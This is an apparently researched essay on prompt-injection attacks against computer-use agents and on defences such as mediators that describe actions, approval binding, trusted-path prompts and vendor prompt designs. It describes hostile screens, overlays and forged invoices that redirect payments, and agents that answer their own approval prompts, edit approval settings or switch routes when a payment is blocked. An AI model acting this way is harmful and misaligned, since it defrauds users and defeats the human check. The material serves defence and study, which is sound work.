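These figures are out of date. The phone and website tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and the competition tested models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which have since been replaced. Most of the competition's models also ran with extended reasoning turned off, although people generally turn it on for difficult tasks. Later models have improved. When Dziemian and colleagues ran their stored attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, 16% succeeded, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

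In June 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, its report on the model's safety tests, that the model had achieved the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. But on computer-use safety tests, it scored between two earlier Claude models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong review of the next system card, reports that resistance to injected instructions improved again. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced the replacements for those models.

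In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 seldom failed when attacks arrived directly in the chat but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Hostile screens are a form of outside content. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as much more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its rules. This is encouraging but only indirect evidence about how the model handles hostile screens.

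These are comparisons with earlier models, so they indicate the direction of progress but not how often a current agent would still follow a hostile screen. In tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker's success rate depended heavily on the number of attempts. According to Superalign, a website that summarises Anthropic's figures, one attempt against a computer-use agent without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

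If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost always succeed. The lower actual figure suggests that every attempt failed in some test cases, while others were easy to attack. A firm can't tell in advance which kind its own bank page or inbox resembles, so a low average rate is little reassurance about a particular payment.

### Whether watching is enough

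There is a good case for having a person watch the agent when the attack is visible. Cao and colleagues consider the attacks in their benchmark easy for people to spot, and their tests assume that nobody is watching. A supervisor who saw a pop-up on a shopping site asking for bank details, and then saw the agent open a folder of private files, could stop the agent at once.

But the benchmark did not measure how well people spot these attacks while supervising, and the competition's scenarios show why spotting them may be difficult. Marking an email as read is normal for an email assistant. In the invoice scenario, a supervisor would expect the agent to open the bank's page and type an account number, so the only unusual thing would be the number itself.

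The supervisor also has to keep watching until the task ends. When Cao and colleagues placed the hostile message among the last items the agent would read, the attacks remained effective, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more vulnerable. An agent with access to files and a command line can do harm that never appears in the window the supervisor watches.

Watching works best if the supervisor checks the consequences of the agent's actions instead of trying to identify the attack. A supervisor who can't see faint text on a bank's page may still stop a theft by comparing the account number in the payment form with last month's before any money moves. This fails if an overlay hides the number, or if the harm is done as soon as the agent acts, as when it sends a private file to an outsider. Live viewing is therefore a useful extra check, but it can't replace protecting what the agent reads.

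### Protecting the agent's input

In July 2026 Zhang and colleagues reported that each of five open-source phone agents was vulnerable to at least six of their seven attacks. Developers can implement most of the proposed countermeasures by changing the agent's software, without retraining the model.

Protected screen capture ensures that the model receives the picture that was on the screen. Some agents save each screenshot in storage that other apps can reach, so another app could alter it before the model reads it. The researchers recommend sending the picture directly from the phone to the agent's software without saving it on the phone. One of the five agents already did this, which left little or no opportunity for tampering. Another option is to take several screenshots in quick succession and check that they match. Neither measure helps when the screen shows a fake page, because the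 model then receives an accurate picture of that page.

The agent's software can increase the picture's contrast before the model sees it, which either makes faint text visible or washes it out. The software can also mask the corners that a person can't see. Zhang and colleagues regard contrast enhancement as partial protection and masking as a workaround. Showing the enhanced picture in the live view could also help supervisors, because they and the agent would then see more nearly the same thing.

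Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions is another recommended defense, but it can fail if the model decides which actions are sensitive. A false screen can cause the model to classify a harmful action as routine, and then no prompt will appear. The decision should therefore depend on what the action does. For example, a rule that every payment needs approval still works when the agent has misread the page.

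Separating instructions from content is a more ambitious defence. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted material from controlling its next step, though the competition did not test any. In one possible design for the invoice, one component would make a plan using only the owner's request. Another would read the invoice and could return only a name, an account number and an amount. The planning component would therefore not receive a sentence in the invoice telling the agent to send its files somewhere.

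This separation is harder for an agent that works through a screen, because the page legitimately determines what the agent does next. The agent has to read the bank's labels and error messages to know where to click. Separation also doesn't help with false data, because a thief's account number is still a valid entry in the account number field.

Cao and colleagues suggest adding a separate guard model that compares each proposed action with the user's request. It could easily stop an agent that starts uploading files while paying an invoice, but a payment of £240 to the wrong account would be much harder to catch because it looks like what the user asked for. They also suggest that the operating system distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, so that it could require further verification before an agent deletes a file, or block the deletion. This second proposal is more dependable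 because it limits the damage even if every model has been misled, although their tests provide no evidence for either.

The remaining option is for the agent to stop reading the screen. Zhang and colleagues point out that apps have no dedicated way to receive commands from agents, so agents use channels meant for debugging or accessibility. Android also gives agents no reliable way to tell a genuine system window from an imitation. If the bank offered a structured interface instead, the agent's software could send it a payee, an account number and an amount, and receive a definite answer. Overlays, faint text and moving buttons would no longer matter, because the agent would not read or click anything on the screen.

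Injected instructions would still matter if agents used structured interfaces instead of screens. In the competition, attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time against tool-using agents, which received material such as emails through structured interfaces, and 3.13% of the time against computer-use agents. The scenarios were different, so this doesn't prove that structured interfaces are riskier, but it does show that they don't make the content trustworthy. In contrast, Superalign's summary reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 when it did a restricted set of coding tasks through text commands. The restriction may have mattered as much as the absence of a screen.

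A structured interface would protect the invoice payment from a false bank page but not from a forged invoice. The supervisor would also lose the live view, because the agent would no longer fill in a form on screen. To check the payment, the firm's owner would need to see the payee, account number and amount that the agent's software was about to send to the bank.

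## Whether a confirmation prompt matches the action

When a person signs a document electronically, software computes the signature from a file, but the person sees only a picture of that file on a screen. If the two differ, the signature is still valid and commits the signer to something they never saw. Designers of digital signatures therefore require the content displayed to match the content signed, a requirement known as "what you see is what you sign." Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, points out that attacks on how documents appear to signers have repeatedly broken this requirement.

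European Union payment standards apply the same idea. Since September 2019, they have required a bank that authenticates an online payment to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code, such as a number the payer types in to approve the payment, must be specific to that amount and payee, and it becomes invalid if either changes. Regulators call this dynamic linking.

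The standards require both an accurate display and binding, which means an approval authorizes only one exact action. Either can fail without the other. Suppose the owner of a firm means to pay a supplier £240, but the form on the bank's page contains £2,400 and another account number. A code that works only for that £2,400 payment satisfies the binding requirement, but it doesn't protect the owner if the screen shows £240 to the supplier.

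### The Bybit theft

Something similar happened to the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. According to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), North Korea stole $1.5 billion from the exchange on or about 21 February 2025.

When attackers stole from the exchange Bybit, its wallet required several people to approve each transaction. S&P Global (2025) reports that senior staff approved every transfer to the attackers. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that the interface showed those staff what appeared to be a legitimate transaction to the intended destination, but they were approving a different one.

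Requiring several approvals protects well against one dishonest or careless employee, but it did not help here because the approvers all relied on the same false display. Binding did not help either. A digital signature is valid only for the exact data it covers, and the staff had signed the transaction used to rob them.

An independent display protects people only if they read it and can understand it. The staff had such a display on their hardware device, a separate gadget that holds the signing keys. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, which helped investigate the theft, says in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* that they approved the transaction without verifying its full details on that device.

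Bybit also used an AI system to look for suspicious withdrawals. Oded Vanunu of Check Point, a security company, told Communications of the ACM that such systems often look for unusual patterns and that a transaction obtained by deception may appear normal. A guard model for an agent could have the same weakness.

### Consent Integrity

In June 2026, Weng, a researcher at Bournemouth University, adapted the signature requirement to AI coding agents, which often ask for approval before running a sensitive command. Many of these agents also write the description that the person approves, so an agent under an attacker's influence can describe a harmless action and carry out a harmful one.

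Weng calls the missing property Consent Integrity. Let $A$ be the action the agent is about to take and $R(A)$ the description that the supervisor sees. The property has four conditions:

1. Truthful rendering: a trusted mediator computes $R(A)$ from $A$ itself, not from the agent's narration.
2. Faithfulness: $R(A)$ includes every fact about $A$ that matters for security, even if somebody has disguised the action.
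3. Trusted path: $R(A)$ reaches the supervisor, and the answer comes back, through a channel that the agent can't draw on, cover or answer.
4. Binding: no other action $A' \neq A$ runs under the approval given for $R(A)$.

A prompt can render an action truthfully without describing it faithfully. A mediator that printed only the raw command would be truthful, since it would add nothing of the agent's. But many people couldn't tell from the raw text that the command deletes their files, so the description would not be faithful. Weng says a faithful description must include any data sent over the network and its destination, code downloaded and run, passwords or keys read, irreversible deletion, increased privileges, and changes to files outside the project folder. An equivalent list for a payment would include the payee, account number, amount and date.

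### Two differences from signatures

A hardware wallet receives the transaction and displays it on its own screen, so compromised software can't change the description its owner sees. This is harder to do with an agent for two reasons.

The agent that normally describes the action may be the adversary. People rely on an agent's narration because the agent has the best information about what it is trying to do and can explain it in plain English. Weng assumes the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the agent's reasoning, its actions and everything it writes. The mediator must therefore work out the description without the agent's help. It can still show the agent's narration if it labels the text as untrusted. That could be quite useful, because an owner who sees the agent's "£240 to the supplier" beside the mediator's "£2,400 to another account" learns that something is wrong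 with the agent as well as the payment.

The other difference is that the mediator may not be able to interpret what it intercepts. A wallet's transaction needs only light decoding before a person can read it. An agent's action may reach the mediator as a low-level event, such as a request to start a program or write to a file, and an attacker may have disguised it. In Weng's example, the agent's narration reads "Apply the recommended editor settings". The mediator decodes the command and warns that it runs code from the internet.

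No analyser, the part of the mediator that interprets actions, can interpret everything. For example, it can't in general establish what a compiled program will do by inspecting it. Complete faithfulness is therefore impossible, so Weng proposes a weaker version in which the description must include every relevant fact that the analyser can reliably extract. If the analyser can't classify an action, the mediator must mark that action as uninspectable or high-risk.

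Under Weng's rule, the supervisor learns when the mediator can't explain an action, and may refuse the action for that reason. An ordinary program that finds nothing suspicious in a command it can't read will probably let the command through. The aim is to prevent all silent bypasses, in which a dangerous action runs although the mediator neither disclosed the danger nor reported that it couldn't interpret the action.

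### The invoice under three designs

The false payment could arise in two ways. The bank's form may already contain £2,400 and the wrong account number when the prompt appears, or the form may be correct then and change after the owner approves the payment. This table shows what happens under three designs, assuming the mediator can read the payment and the owner reads the prompt.

| Design | The form is wrong before the prompt | The form changes after approval |
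|---|---|---|
| The agent's narration | The prompt shows £240 to the supplier, the owner approves it, and £2,400 goes to another account | The same |
| A mediator's description | The prompt shows £2,400 and the other account number, so the owner can refuse | The prompt correctly shows £240, the owner approves it, and £2,400 leaves |
| A mediator's description with binding | The owner can refuse | The mediator blocks the changed payment |

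Under the narration design, the result is the same whether the agent is lying, has followed an injected instruction or has misread a decimal point. Asking the agent to be more careful might reduce honest mistakes, but it doesn't help the owner detect the ones that remain.

The mediator's description deals with all three causes because it comes from the payment. The owner can easily spot this case from the amount, since they know the invoice was for £240. A wrong account number alone would be harder to notice.

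Without binding, the owner is still exposed for as long as the approval remains usable. The delay might be a fraction of a second, or it might be twenty minutes if the agent has other steps to complete before it sends the payment. Binding closes this gap. When the owner approves a payment, the mediator stores a hash of it, a short fingerprint computed from the payment's details. Just before the payment goes out, the mediator computes the fingerprint again and allows the payment only if

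$$h(A') = h(A)$$

where $A$ is the approved payment and $A'$ is the one about to run. Changing £240 to £2,400 produces a different fingerprint, so the check fails.

The fingerprint has to cover the right details. If it leaves out the account number, an attacker can still redirect the money. If it includes an irrelevant detail that changes constantly, such as the time of the latest screenshot, the mediator will block legitimate payments. Weng's mediator therefore converts each action into a standard form before computing the fingerprint.

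A fourth combination, which binds the approval to the exact action but relies on the agent's narration to describe it, is less safe than it looks. If the form contained a £2,400 payment and the agent described it as "£240 to the supplier", the owner would approve £240 and the software would ensure that exactly the £2,400 payment went through. Essentially the same thing happened at Bybit.

### The prototype

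Weng wrote the analyser, the description generator, and the binding check in about 500 lines of Python. The program tries to decode disguised commands, reads any script a command would run, and tracks which files came from the internet. It asks for approval only if it finds a danger or can't interpret the action. The analysis takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on average, so speed is not an obstacle.

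The main test used GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary programs on Unix computers. Weng turned it into 1,330 commands involving 478 programs. To measure the prototype's drawbacks in everyday use, Weng also ran it on 28,798 examples from tldr-pages, a public collection of normal commands for 6,503 tools.

| Result | 1,330 abuse commands | 28,798 ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
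| Passed without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |
| Marked uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Prompted because of an identified danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |

The prototype missed one abuse in ten. All the misses involved programs on its trust list, which can run without a prompt if the analyser finds nothing wrong. Of the 133 commands that passed, 85 wrote to temporary folders, 19 wrote files that could do harm only if something used them later, and 8 were harmless basic operations such as creating a folder. The remaining 21 were clear failures of analysis.

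The prototype caught 90% of the abuses, but in about two-thirds of those cases it only labeled the command "uninspectable", meaning it couldn't interpret it. A supervisor would have received a specific warning for fewer than a third of the abuses. The label was also more common on ordinary commands than on abusive ones. That comparison is rough because the two collections cover different tools, but a supervisor clearly couldn't treat the label as a sign of danger.

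Nearly all the ordinary commands labeled uninspectable got that label only because their tool wasn't on the trust list. Adding tools to the list would reduce prompts, but it would also let more abuses pass without one, because an attacker can abuse a trusted tool. Removing tools would let fewer abuses pass but add prompts, and people pay less attention to prompts they see constantly. Weng argues that a mediator of this kind can adjust this trade-off but can't avoid it.

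Weng cut silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0% by extending the analyser to recognise more dangerous writes and attempts to read passwords. The 87% figure is also probably too pessimistic for a typical user, because the collection includes examples for thousands of obscure tools, while most people use a few common ones repeatedly.

Weng also tried 22 disguised or misdescribed attacks. A design that relied on the agent's narration approved all of them, while the prototype explained 17 and flagged the other 5. The prototype also blocked all three attempts to swap an action after approval. These results deserve little weight because Weng wrote both the attacks and the analyser. An earlier version scored perfectly on its own test set but missed common abuses, so Weng recommends relying on the 10% figure.

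The tests covered only part of the design. Weng assumed that every action would pass through the mediator and that the agent could not interfere with the prompt, but the prototype implements neither protection. The tests used simulated agents rather than commercial ones. Weng did not test whether people understand the descriptions, leaving that to later research. The results are useful evidence about how well a program can describe commands, but they don't show that a supervisor using the program would make better decisions.

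### Commands are easier to interpret than clicks

A more basic objection is that Weng tested typed commands, while computer-use agents mostly click. A command usually names a program and the files or addresses it will affect, but a click is just a pair of coordinates, which might mean "Pay" on one page and "Cancel" on another. A mediator that intercepted only the click would have almost no information about the action to show the user.

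The mediator could use other sources to work out what the action will do, but each has a problem. If it reads the screen, an overlay can mislead it just as the overlay misleads the agent. If it reads the page's structured list of buttons and fields, it may find that the agent is about to press a button labelled "Pay", but the page's author chose that label, so it may not match what the button does. The request the browser is about to send to the bank would be better evidence, because it is closest to what the bank will act on. But each bank has its own format, and when a payment takes several pages, the last request may contain only a reference number for details entered earlier.

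The rule about uninspectable actions would prevent such a mediator from misleading users, but it would also make the mediator unusable, because almost every click would have to be marked. The objection therefore holds for a general-purpose mediator that has no information about the applications it monitors.

One reply is that the application itself should describe the action. The bank's software has the details of the payment that the "Pay" button will make, so the mediator could get the payee, account number and amount from the bank.

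Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, describe a design like this. The people who deploy an agent register each form that can have a lasting effect, together with a small program that converts a submission into a standard record. The system does not try to interpret pixels. The record has ten fields, including who is acting, the operation, the recipient, the quantity and the purpose. For the invoice, the quantity would be £2,400 and the recipient the other account. The system rejects a submission if any field is missing, and default values must be filled in before the authorisation check so that a hidden default can't change the result.

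This would greatly reduce the problem, since the application would have to describe only a few actions, such as paying, sending, deleting and publishing. Most other actions, such as opening a menu or scrolling through an invoice, have no lasting effect and need no description.

But somebody has to do the work for each application and repeat it when a form changes. Zhu and Wang's reference version covers 12 kinds of action and was tested on data already organised into the necessary fields. They have not shown that an existing banking site could supply those data. The approach also relies on whoever runs the application to describe actions honestly. A bank has good reason to do so, but a fraudulent shop could describe a £2,400 order as a £240 one. An agent that visits unfamiliar websites will therefore still meet many forms that no trustworthy source can describe.

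For payments, much of the solution already exists. European standards require dynamic linking, which means the bank must tell the payer the amount and payee and tie the authentication code to both. If the bank sends these details to the owner's phone, the owner has a description that comes from the bank and is tied to the payment, so the agent's own prompt matters much less. This works only if the agent can't read or enter the code. The standards also exempt some payments from authentication, including many small ones.

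### Every route to the same effect

An accurate prompt on the bank's page is also not enough if the agent can pay in another way. If the bank offers business customers a direct connection, the agent might use it to make a payment that the owner stopped on the web page. The agent need not be malicious, because a capable agent may try another method when one is blocked.

Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent with permission to let someone read a software project. The dialog box for granting access has a proper check, but a command that does the same thing bypasses it. They propose that developers start from the lasting effect, such as money leaving an account, and work backwards to find every route that leads to it. Each route must then pass through a checkpoint. They state the requirement as

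$$\forall r,\ \forall \pi : u_r \leadsto d_r, \quad V(\pi) \cap \mathrm{Cut} \neq \varnothing$$

Here $r$ is a route, $u_r$ is the point where the agent enters it, and $d_r$ is the point where the effect becomes lasting. $\pi$ is any path between them, $V(\pi)$ is the set of points on that path, and $\mathrm{Cut}$ is the set of checkpoints. The formula means that every path from $u_r$ to $d_r$ passes through at least one checkpoint.

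Each request goes through the system twice. In the preparation stage, the system converts the request to the standard record, checks it against the agent's permission, and issues a single-use ticket. In the commit stage, just before the action takes effect, it converts the request again and checks that nothing relevant has changed. The ticket covers the current state of the target as well as the action. For example, if the supplier's saved bank details changed after approval, the ticket would no longer work, even though the agent's request still named the same supplier.

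A ticket also works on only one route, because the web page and the direct connection may have different defaults for the same payment. The web page might schedule it for the next day, while the direct connection might send it immediately or take it from a different account. If the agent switches routes, the system cancels the old ticket and checks the action again. If the effect is the same, the supervisor's permission remains valid and they do not have to answer another prompt.

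Switching routes could also cause the firm to pay twice. Suppose the bank's page freezes after the agent clicks "Pay", and the agent tries again through the direct connection. Zhu and Wang's system gives both attempts the same identifier, derived from the original task, and allows only one to take effect. If no valid receipt arrives, the system reports the outcome as indeterminate rather than failed, because a reported failure might lead the agent to start a new payment.

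An owner who approves actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from combining them. The owner might let an agent read a confidential contract in one program and later email an outside accountant from another. Neither approval covers sending the contract to the accountant. The system therefore labels confidential material when the agent reads it and requires separate permission to send it outside.

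Zhu and Wang tested the design on 1,732 scenarios, running each through two versions of the software. A check on only one interface gave the correct result in 576 scenarios (33.3%). Applying one policy to every interface raised this to 1,440 (83.1%). The scenarios it missed involved switching routes, changes after approval and harmful combinations. The complete design handled all 1,732 correctly.

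The perfect score shows that the design does what its inventors intended, but not how it would perform in a real office. The inventors wrote the scenarios and the expected answers, and the system ran in a simulated world with 60 registered routes. The comparison is more informative because it shows which kinds of failure each protection addresses, but the percentages depend on how many scenarios of each kind the inventors included.

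The guarantee also covers only the routes on the list. Nobody can prove from the list alone that it is complete, and a software update may add a new route. An unrestricted command line is particularly difficult because an agent can use it to write a program that does almost anything. Zhu and Wang recommend either limiting it to a set of defined operations or excluding it from the protected system, and therefore from the guarantee.

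For the invoice, this is a strong reason to put the check at the bank. The firm would struggle to list every way its agent might reach the bank, but they all lead to the same account. If the bank requires the owner's approval before money leaves, that requirement applies whether the agent uses a web page, an app or a command. No outside party controls access to files on the firm's own computer, so the operating system would have to check actions on them.

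### Whether approval of a misdescribed action is consent

In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* (2026) reported that the approval steps in six AI coding assistants either didn't show which file the assistant would really change or let the change happen before the user approved it. Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed the problem, while Augment and Windsurf only acknowledged the reports. Anthropic said the case was outside its threat model, but later said that it had shipped a warning nine days before Wiz reported the problem. The problem may not be fully resolved, since 송태섭's *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (2026) describes a security researcher's claim that one version of Anthropic's tool still showed a misleading file location in November.

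The disagreement was partly about what an approval means. Anthropic originally argued that users are responsible for the result because they first confirm that they trust a folder and then approve the edit. Wiz presents this position as coherent but counters that informed consent requires accurate information, so a person who approves a change to one file has not meaningfully agreed to a change to another.

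Wiz has the better argument about consent. People agree to an action as they understand it, and a confirmation prompt is meant to give them that understanding. Some inaccuracies don't affect consent. If the prompt for the invoice gives the supplier's old trading name but the right account, the owner would probably have approved the payment anyway. But the owner would not have approved paying £2,400 to a stranger, so pressing "Approve" on a prompt for £240 is not consent to that payment. This is true whether the false description came from an attacker or an honest mistake, because the owner didn't know about the real payment in either case.

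Anthropic's argument is stronger if the earlier decision to trust the folder counts as broad consent. People often agree to a type of action without seeing each instance. For example, an owner who tells an agent to pay any invoice under £500 from an existing supplier has consented to a £240 payment without seeing a prompt. But that consent doesn't cover a £2,400 payment to a stranger, and trusting a folder doesn't obviously cover changes elsewhere on the computer. A company that shows a prompt for an individual action also invites the user to rely on it, so it can't easily argue afterwards that the earlier, general decision was enough.

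A person can be partly responsible for a loss without having agreed to the action that caused it. Bybit's staff may have been careless not to check their hardware devices, and an employer might reasonably hold them partly responsible, but they did not agree to send the money to thieves. A user who trusts a folder from an unknown source may also be careless, but the software maker is still responsible for displaying the right file.

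A supervisor who approves an action marked "uninspectable" knows that the description is incomplete and accepts the risk. This is genuine consent to running something unknown, but not to whatever the action turns out to do. The consent also means less if the software gives the supervisor no practical alternative, as when most ordinary commands carry the same label and the work can't continue without approving them.

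The distinction affects what companies should record. A log entry that contains only "approved by user" is the same whether the prompt was accurate or false. To find out what the owner agreed to, an investigator would need the exact text of the prompt as well as the payment the bank received.

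## Approval screens the agent cannot draw on or answer

An accurate description of a payment helps the firm's owner only if it arrives unchanged and only the owner can answer it. Weng's Consent Integrity relies on a trusted path to ensure both, but the prototype did not include one. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a trusted path as a mechanism through which a user, with an input device, communicates directly with a system's security functions, the parts that enforce its rules. Only the user or those functions can activate the mechanism, and untrusted software can't imitate it.

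For a confirmation prompt, this amounts to three demands:

1. The person knows that the prompt is genuine.
2. Nothing else can alter it.
3. Only the person can answer it.

An approval screen can stop an agent from answering it and still let the agent draw on it. Suppose a bank's phone app asks for the owner's fingerprint before it sends £240. No program can supply the fingerprint, but an overlay could still cover the payee's name.

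If the computer shows an approval prompt in a strip of the screen where no other program can draw, the owner can be sure that the prompt is genuine and complete. But if its "Approve" button accepts ordinary mouse clicks, an agent that controls the mouse can press it.

A prompt that an agent cannot alter or answer may still be easy to copy. Microsoft acknowledges in *How User Account Control works* that malware can imitate the prompts Windows shows before giving a program administrator rights. A copy is much more dangerous if it asks for a secret, such as a password, than if it asks only for a yes or no. Clicking "Yes" on a copy gives the malware no extra rights, because the real prompt never received an answer, but the malware may collect any password the user types.

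### Established designs and what they assume

A reserved key sequence lets the user start the exchange. On Windows, Ctrl+Alt+Delete opens a screen drawn by Windows itself, because ordinary programs can't intercept that combination. A hostile program can draw a perfect copy of the sign-in screen, but a user who presses the keys first gets the real one. This works only if Windows is intact and the user remembers to press the keys, since a copy won't include a prompt to do so.

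Reserved keys suit signing in better than supervising an agent. The owner doesn't know when the agent will reach the payment, so the system has to start the exchange. For exchanges the system starts, *SC-11 Trusted Path*, part of NIST's catalogue of security controls, requires that the user can unmistakably recognise the source. It suggests an area of the display that other applications can't access, or an identifier they can't fake.

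Windows shows administrator prompts on a separate "secure desktop", which only Windows processes can reach. It dims the user's normal desktop, and the user must answer the prompt before continuing. Microsoft's *User Account Control* settings reference explains that on the ordinary desktop, a program could use a false pointer to trick the user into pressing "Allow".

The secure desktop protects users only while it is turned on, and under the least strict setting Windows approves administrators' requests without a prompt. The prompt shows little beyond the program's publisher and a grey or yellow colour based on it, which doesn't help users judge a payment. A company that makes agents can't show its own payment prompt on the secure desktop unless Microsoft provides a way.

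Android Protected Confirmation comes closer to what is required for approving payments. An app supplies a short statement, such as "Pay £240 to this account", and the phone displays it in an interface that its hardware protects from the rest of Android. If the user accepts, the app can sign the statement with a key stored on the phone. According to Google's *Android Protected Confirmation*, the signature indicates with very high confidence that the user saw the statement and agreed to it. Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation* adds that this holds even if an attacker has compromised Android. An agent that operates the phone through Android should therefore be unable to answer the prompt. The bank still has to check that the signed statement matches the payment it is about to make.

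The feature's future is uncertain. A change to Android's source code marked it as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on it. OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a copy of that change on the site of an Android variant, explains that few app developers had adopted the feature and that phone makers found it expensive because each had to write and maintain protected display code for its own devices. It also describes the more common alternatives as less secure. A later change, OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, undid the first to "fix inadvertent partial deprecation". That wording leaves unclear whether Google meant to keep the feature or to withdraw it more thoroughly later. Google's documentation still presents it as available on supported devices with Android 9 or later, but a bank couldn't count on its customers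 having one.

The approval prompt can appear on a second device that the agent doesn't operate. For a bank payment, the bank sends the payee, account number and amount to the owner's phone and holds the payment until the owner accepts it there. This works without any special protection on the computer, even if malware controls it completely. It assumes that the phone is free of malware and that the agent can't reach the message by another route.

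The second assumption fails easily. When a bank emails a confirmation link, the email is a separate channel for a person, but the firm's agent can open the link because it has just read the invoice in the same email program. The agent can also read a code sent by text message if the owner's phone messages appear on the computer.

### Certifying a page by watching the screen

*vWitness* (Shuang, Zhao and Lie, 2023) lists several drawbacks of confirmation through another channel. The message often arrives after the service has already acted, the channel may be insecure, and the extra step burdens the user. A bank can avoid the first problem by holding the payment until the owner replies, but the others remain.

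Their alternative keeps the whole transaction on one computer and adds an independent witness. vWitness runs beneath the operating system, in software that divides the computer into separate virtual machines, so malware in the user's part of the computer can't tamper with it. It works as follows:

1. The bank's server sends the web page together with a specification of how the page should look and which fields the user will fill in.
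2. vWitness captures the screen about four times a second, at random moments so that malware can't predict them.
3. Image-recognition models compare the picture with the specification. They tolerate harmless differences in fonts and rendering.
4. vWitness follows visible signs such as the text cursor and keeps its own record of what the user enters.
5. When the user submits the page, vWitness checks the outgoing request against that record and signs the request if they agree. The server then verifies the signature.

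If the screen showed £240 while the browser sent £2,400, the request would not match the record and would get no signature.

Shuang and colleagues report that vWitness validated pages and interactions with 99.97% accuracy. In a smaller test on whole screens, the image model detected 39 of 40 examples of clickjacking, and a separate text model detected the other one. vWitness also accepted all 100 harmless forms displayed on different systems. The models were less reliable against direct attacks. When the researchers subtly altered characters to fool the text model, its most robust version judged about 69% of them correctly. Changing a sentence's meaning usually requires altering several characters, so such an attack is less likely to succeed than that figure suggests, but changing an amount may require altering only one.

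vWitness adds only about 0.2 seconds to the final request for a user who spends at least five seconds on a page, because it does most of the checking while the user is typing. It could handle 2,255 of 2,585 common web forms (87%), though the standard was fairly generous and counted a form if at least 90% of its elements were supported. Two earlier systems based on small, protected browsers handled 0.8% and 7.6%.

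Setting up vWitness is the larger burden. Every user needs the additional software layer and a signing key, and every participating website must supply specifications and remove unpredictable content, such as advertisements, from protected pages. vWitness can't check file uploads and doesn't protect against a dishonest website.

vWitness also assumes an honest user who pays attention to the values they enter. If an agent types a wrong account number into the bank's genuine form, the page is correct and the request matches what was typed, so a check that looked only for tampering would not flag it. vWitness could still protect the screen on which the owner reviews the payment, but something else would have to establish that the owner, and not the agent, pressed the button.

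### When the agent has the mouse

Designers of these systems mostly wanted to stop malicious software from imitating a person. They could treat a click that arrived through the proper channel as evidence that a person had made a decision. Once the owner has authorised an agent to click and type, a click is no longer evidence of that.

An agent can approve its own payment without a bad motive. If its task is to pay an invoice and the next screenshot shows a box with an "Approve" button, clicking the button is the obvious next step, as it would be with a cookie notice.

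An agent is less likely to answer its own approval prompt if the prompt is left out of its screenshots, because it can't read the prompt. But an agent that clicks at fixed coordinates could still hit the approval button by accident if the prompt appeared over its target, so the agent's software also has to keep the agent's clicks and keystrokes away from the prompt. An agent with a command line may also be able to edit the settings that determine which actions need approval, so those settings need protection too.

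### Where four companies put the prompt

The companies' guides describe very different arrangements. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* covers the company's coding assistant, and Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* covers its assistant for office work. OpenAI's *Computer Use* covers Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* covers an agent that works remotely. Google's *Computer Use* is for developers who build their own agents. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview for Copilot Actions, an agent that operates Windows programs.

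| Product | Where the agent works | Who draws the prompt | What the person has to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, from Anthropic | The user's own Mac desktop | Claude Code, in a text window that it leaves out of screenshots | Each app, once per session |
| Claude Cowork, from Anthropic | The user's own desktop, by default in background windows on recent Macs | Not stated | Each app |
| Codex, from OpenAI | The user's own Mac desktop | The Codex app, which the agent can't operate | Each app, unless the user has chosen "Always allow"; some sensitive actions |
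| ChatGPT agent, from OpenAI | Its own virtual computer | ChatGPT | Actions of consequence |
| Agents built on Gemini, from Google | Wherever the developer runs them; Google advises an isolated machine | The developer's application | Actions that Google's safety system flags |
| Copilot Actions, from Microsoft | A separate Windows session with its own account | Windows, for access to files; not stated for other actions | Access to personal folders, by default |

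Separate computers and sessions are the strongest of these arrangements because the agent's mouse doesn't reach the screen where the person answers. Microsoft says in *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) that its newer session isolation separates the agent from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices, which reduces the risk of faked screens and injected input. But the first release supports only non-interactive sessions, so it may be of little immediate use to agents that work through a screen.

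On a shared desktop, safety depends on the agent's software enforcing the right limits on what the agent can do. OpenAI's rules for Codex are the clearest example. The agent can't operate Codex itself or any terminal program (a window for typed commands), because doing so could bypass Codex's security policies. It also can't enter an administrator's password or approve the computer's own security and privacy prompts.

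Claude Code hides its prompts from the agent, which Anthropic says stops them from feeding back into the model. The agent can control only approved apps, and in terminal programs it can click but not type. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude could still click on the window containing its own prompts if the user had approved that terminal program for the task. Claude Code also reserves the Esc key as a trusted way for the user to stop the agent, though not to approve its actions. Pressing Esc works anywhere, and the software absorbs the keypress so that injected instructions can't make the agent dismiss a dialog box with it.

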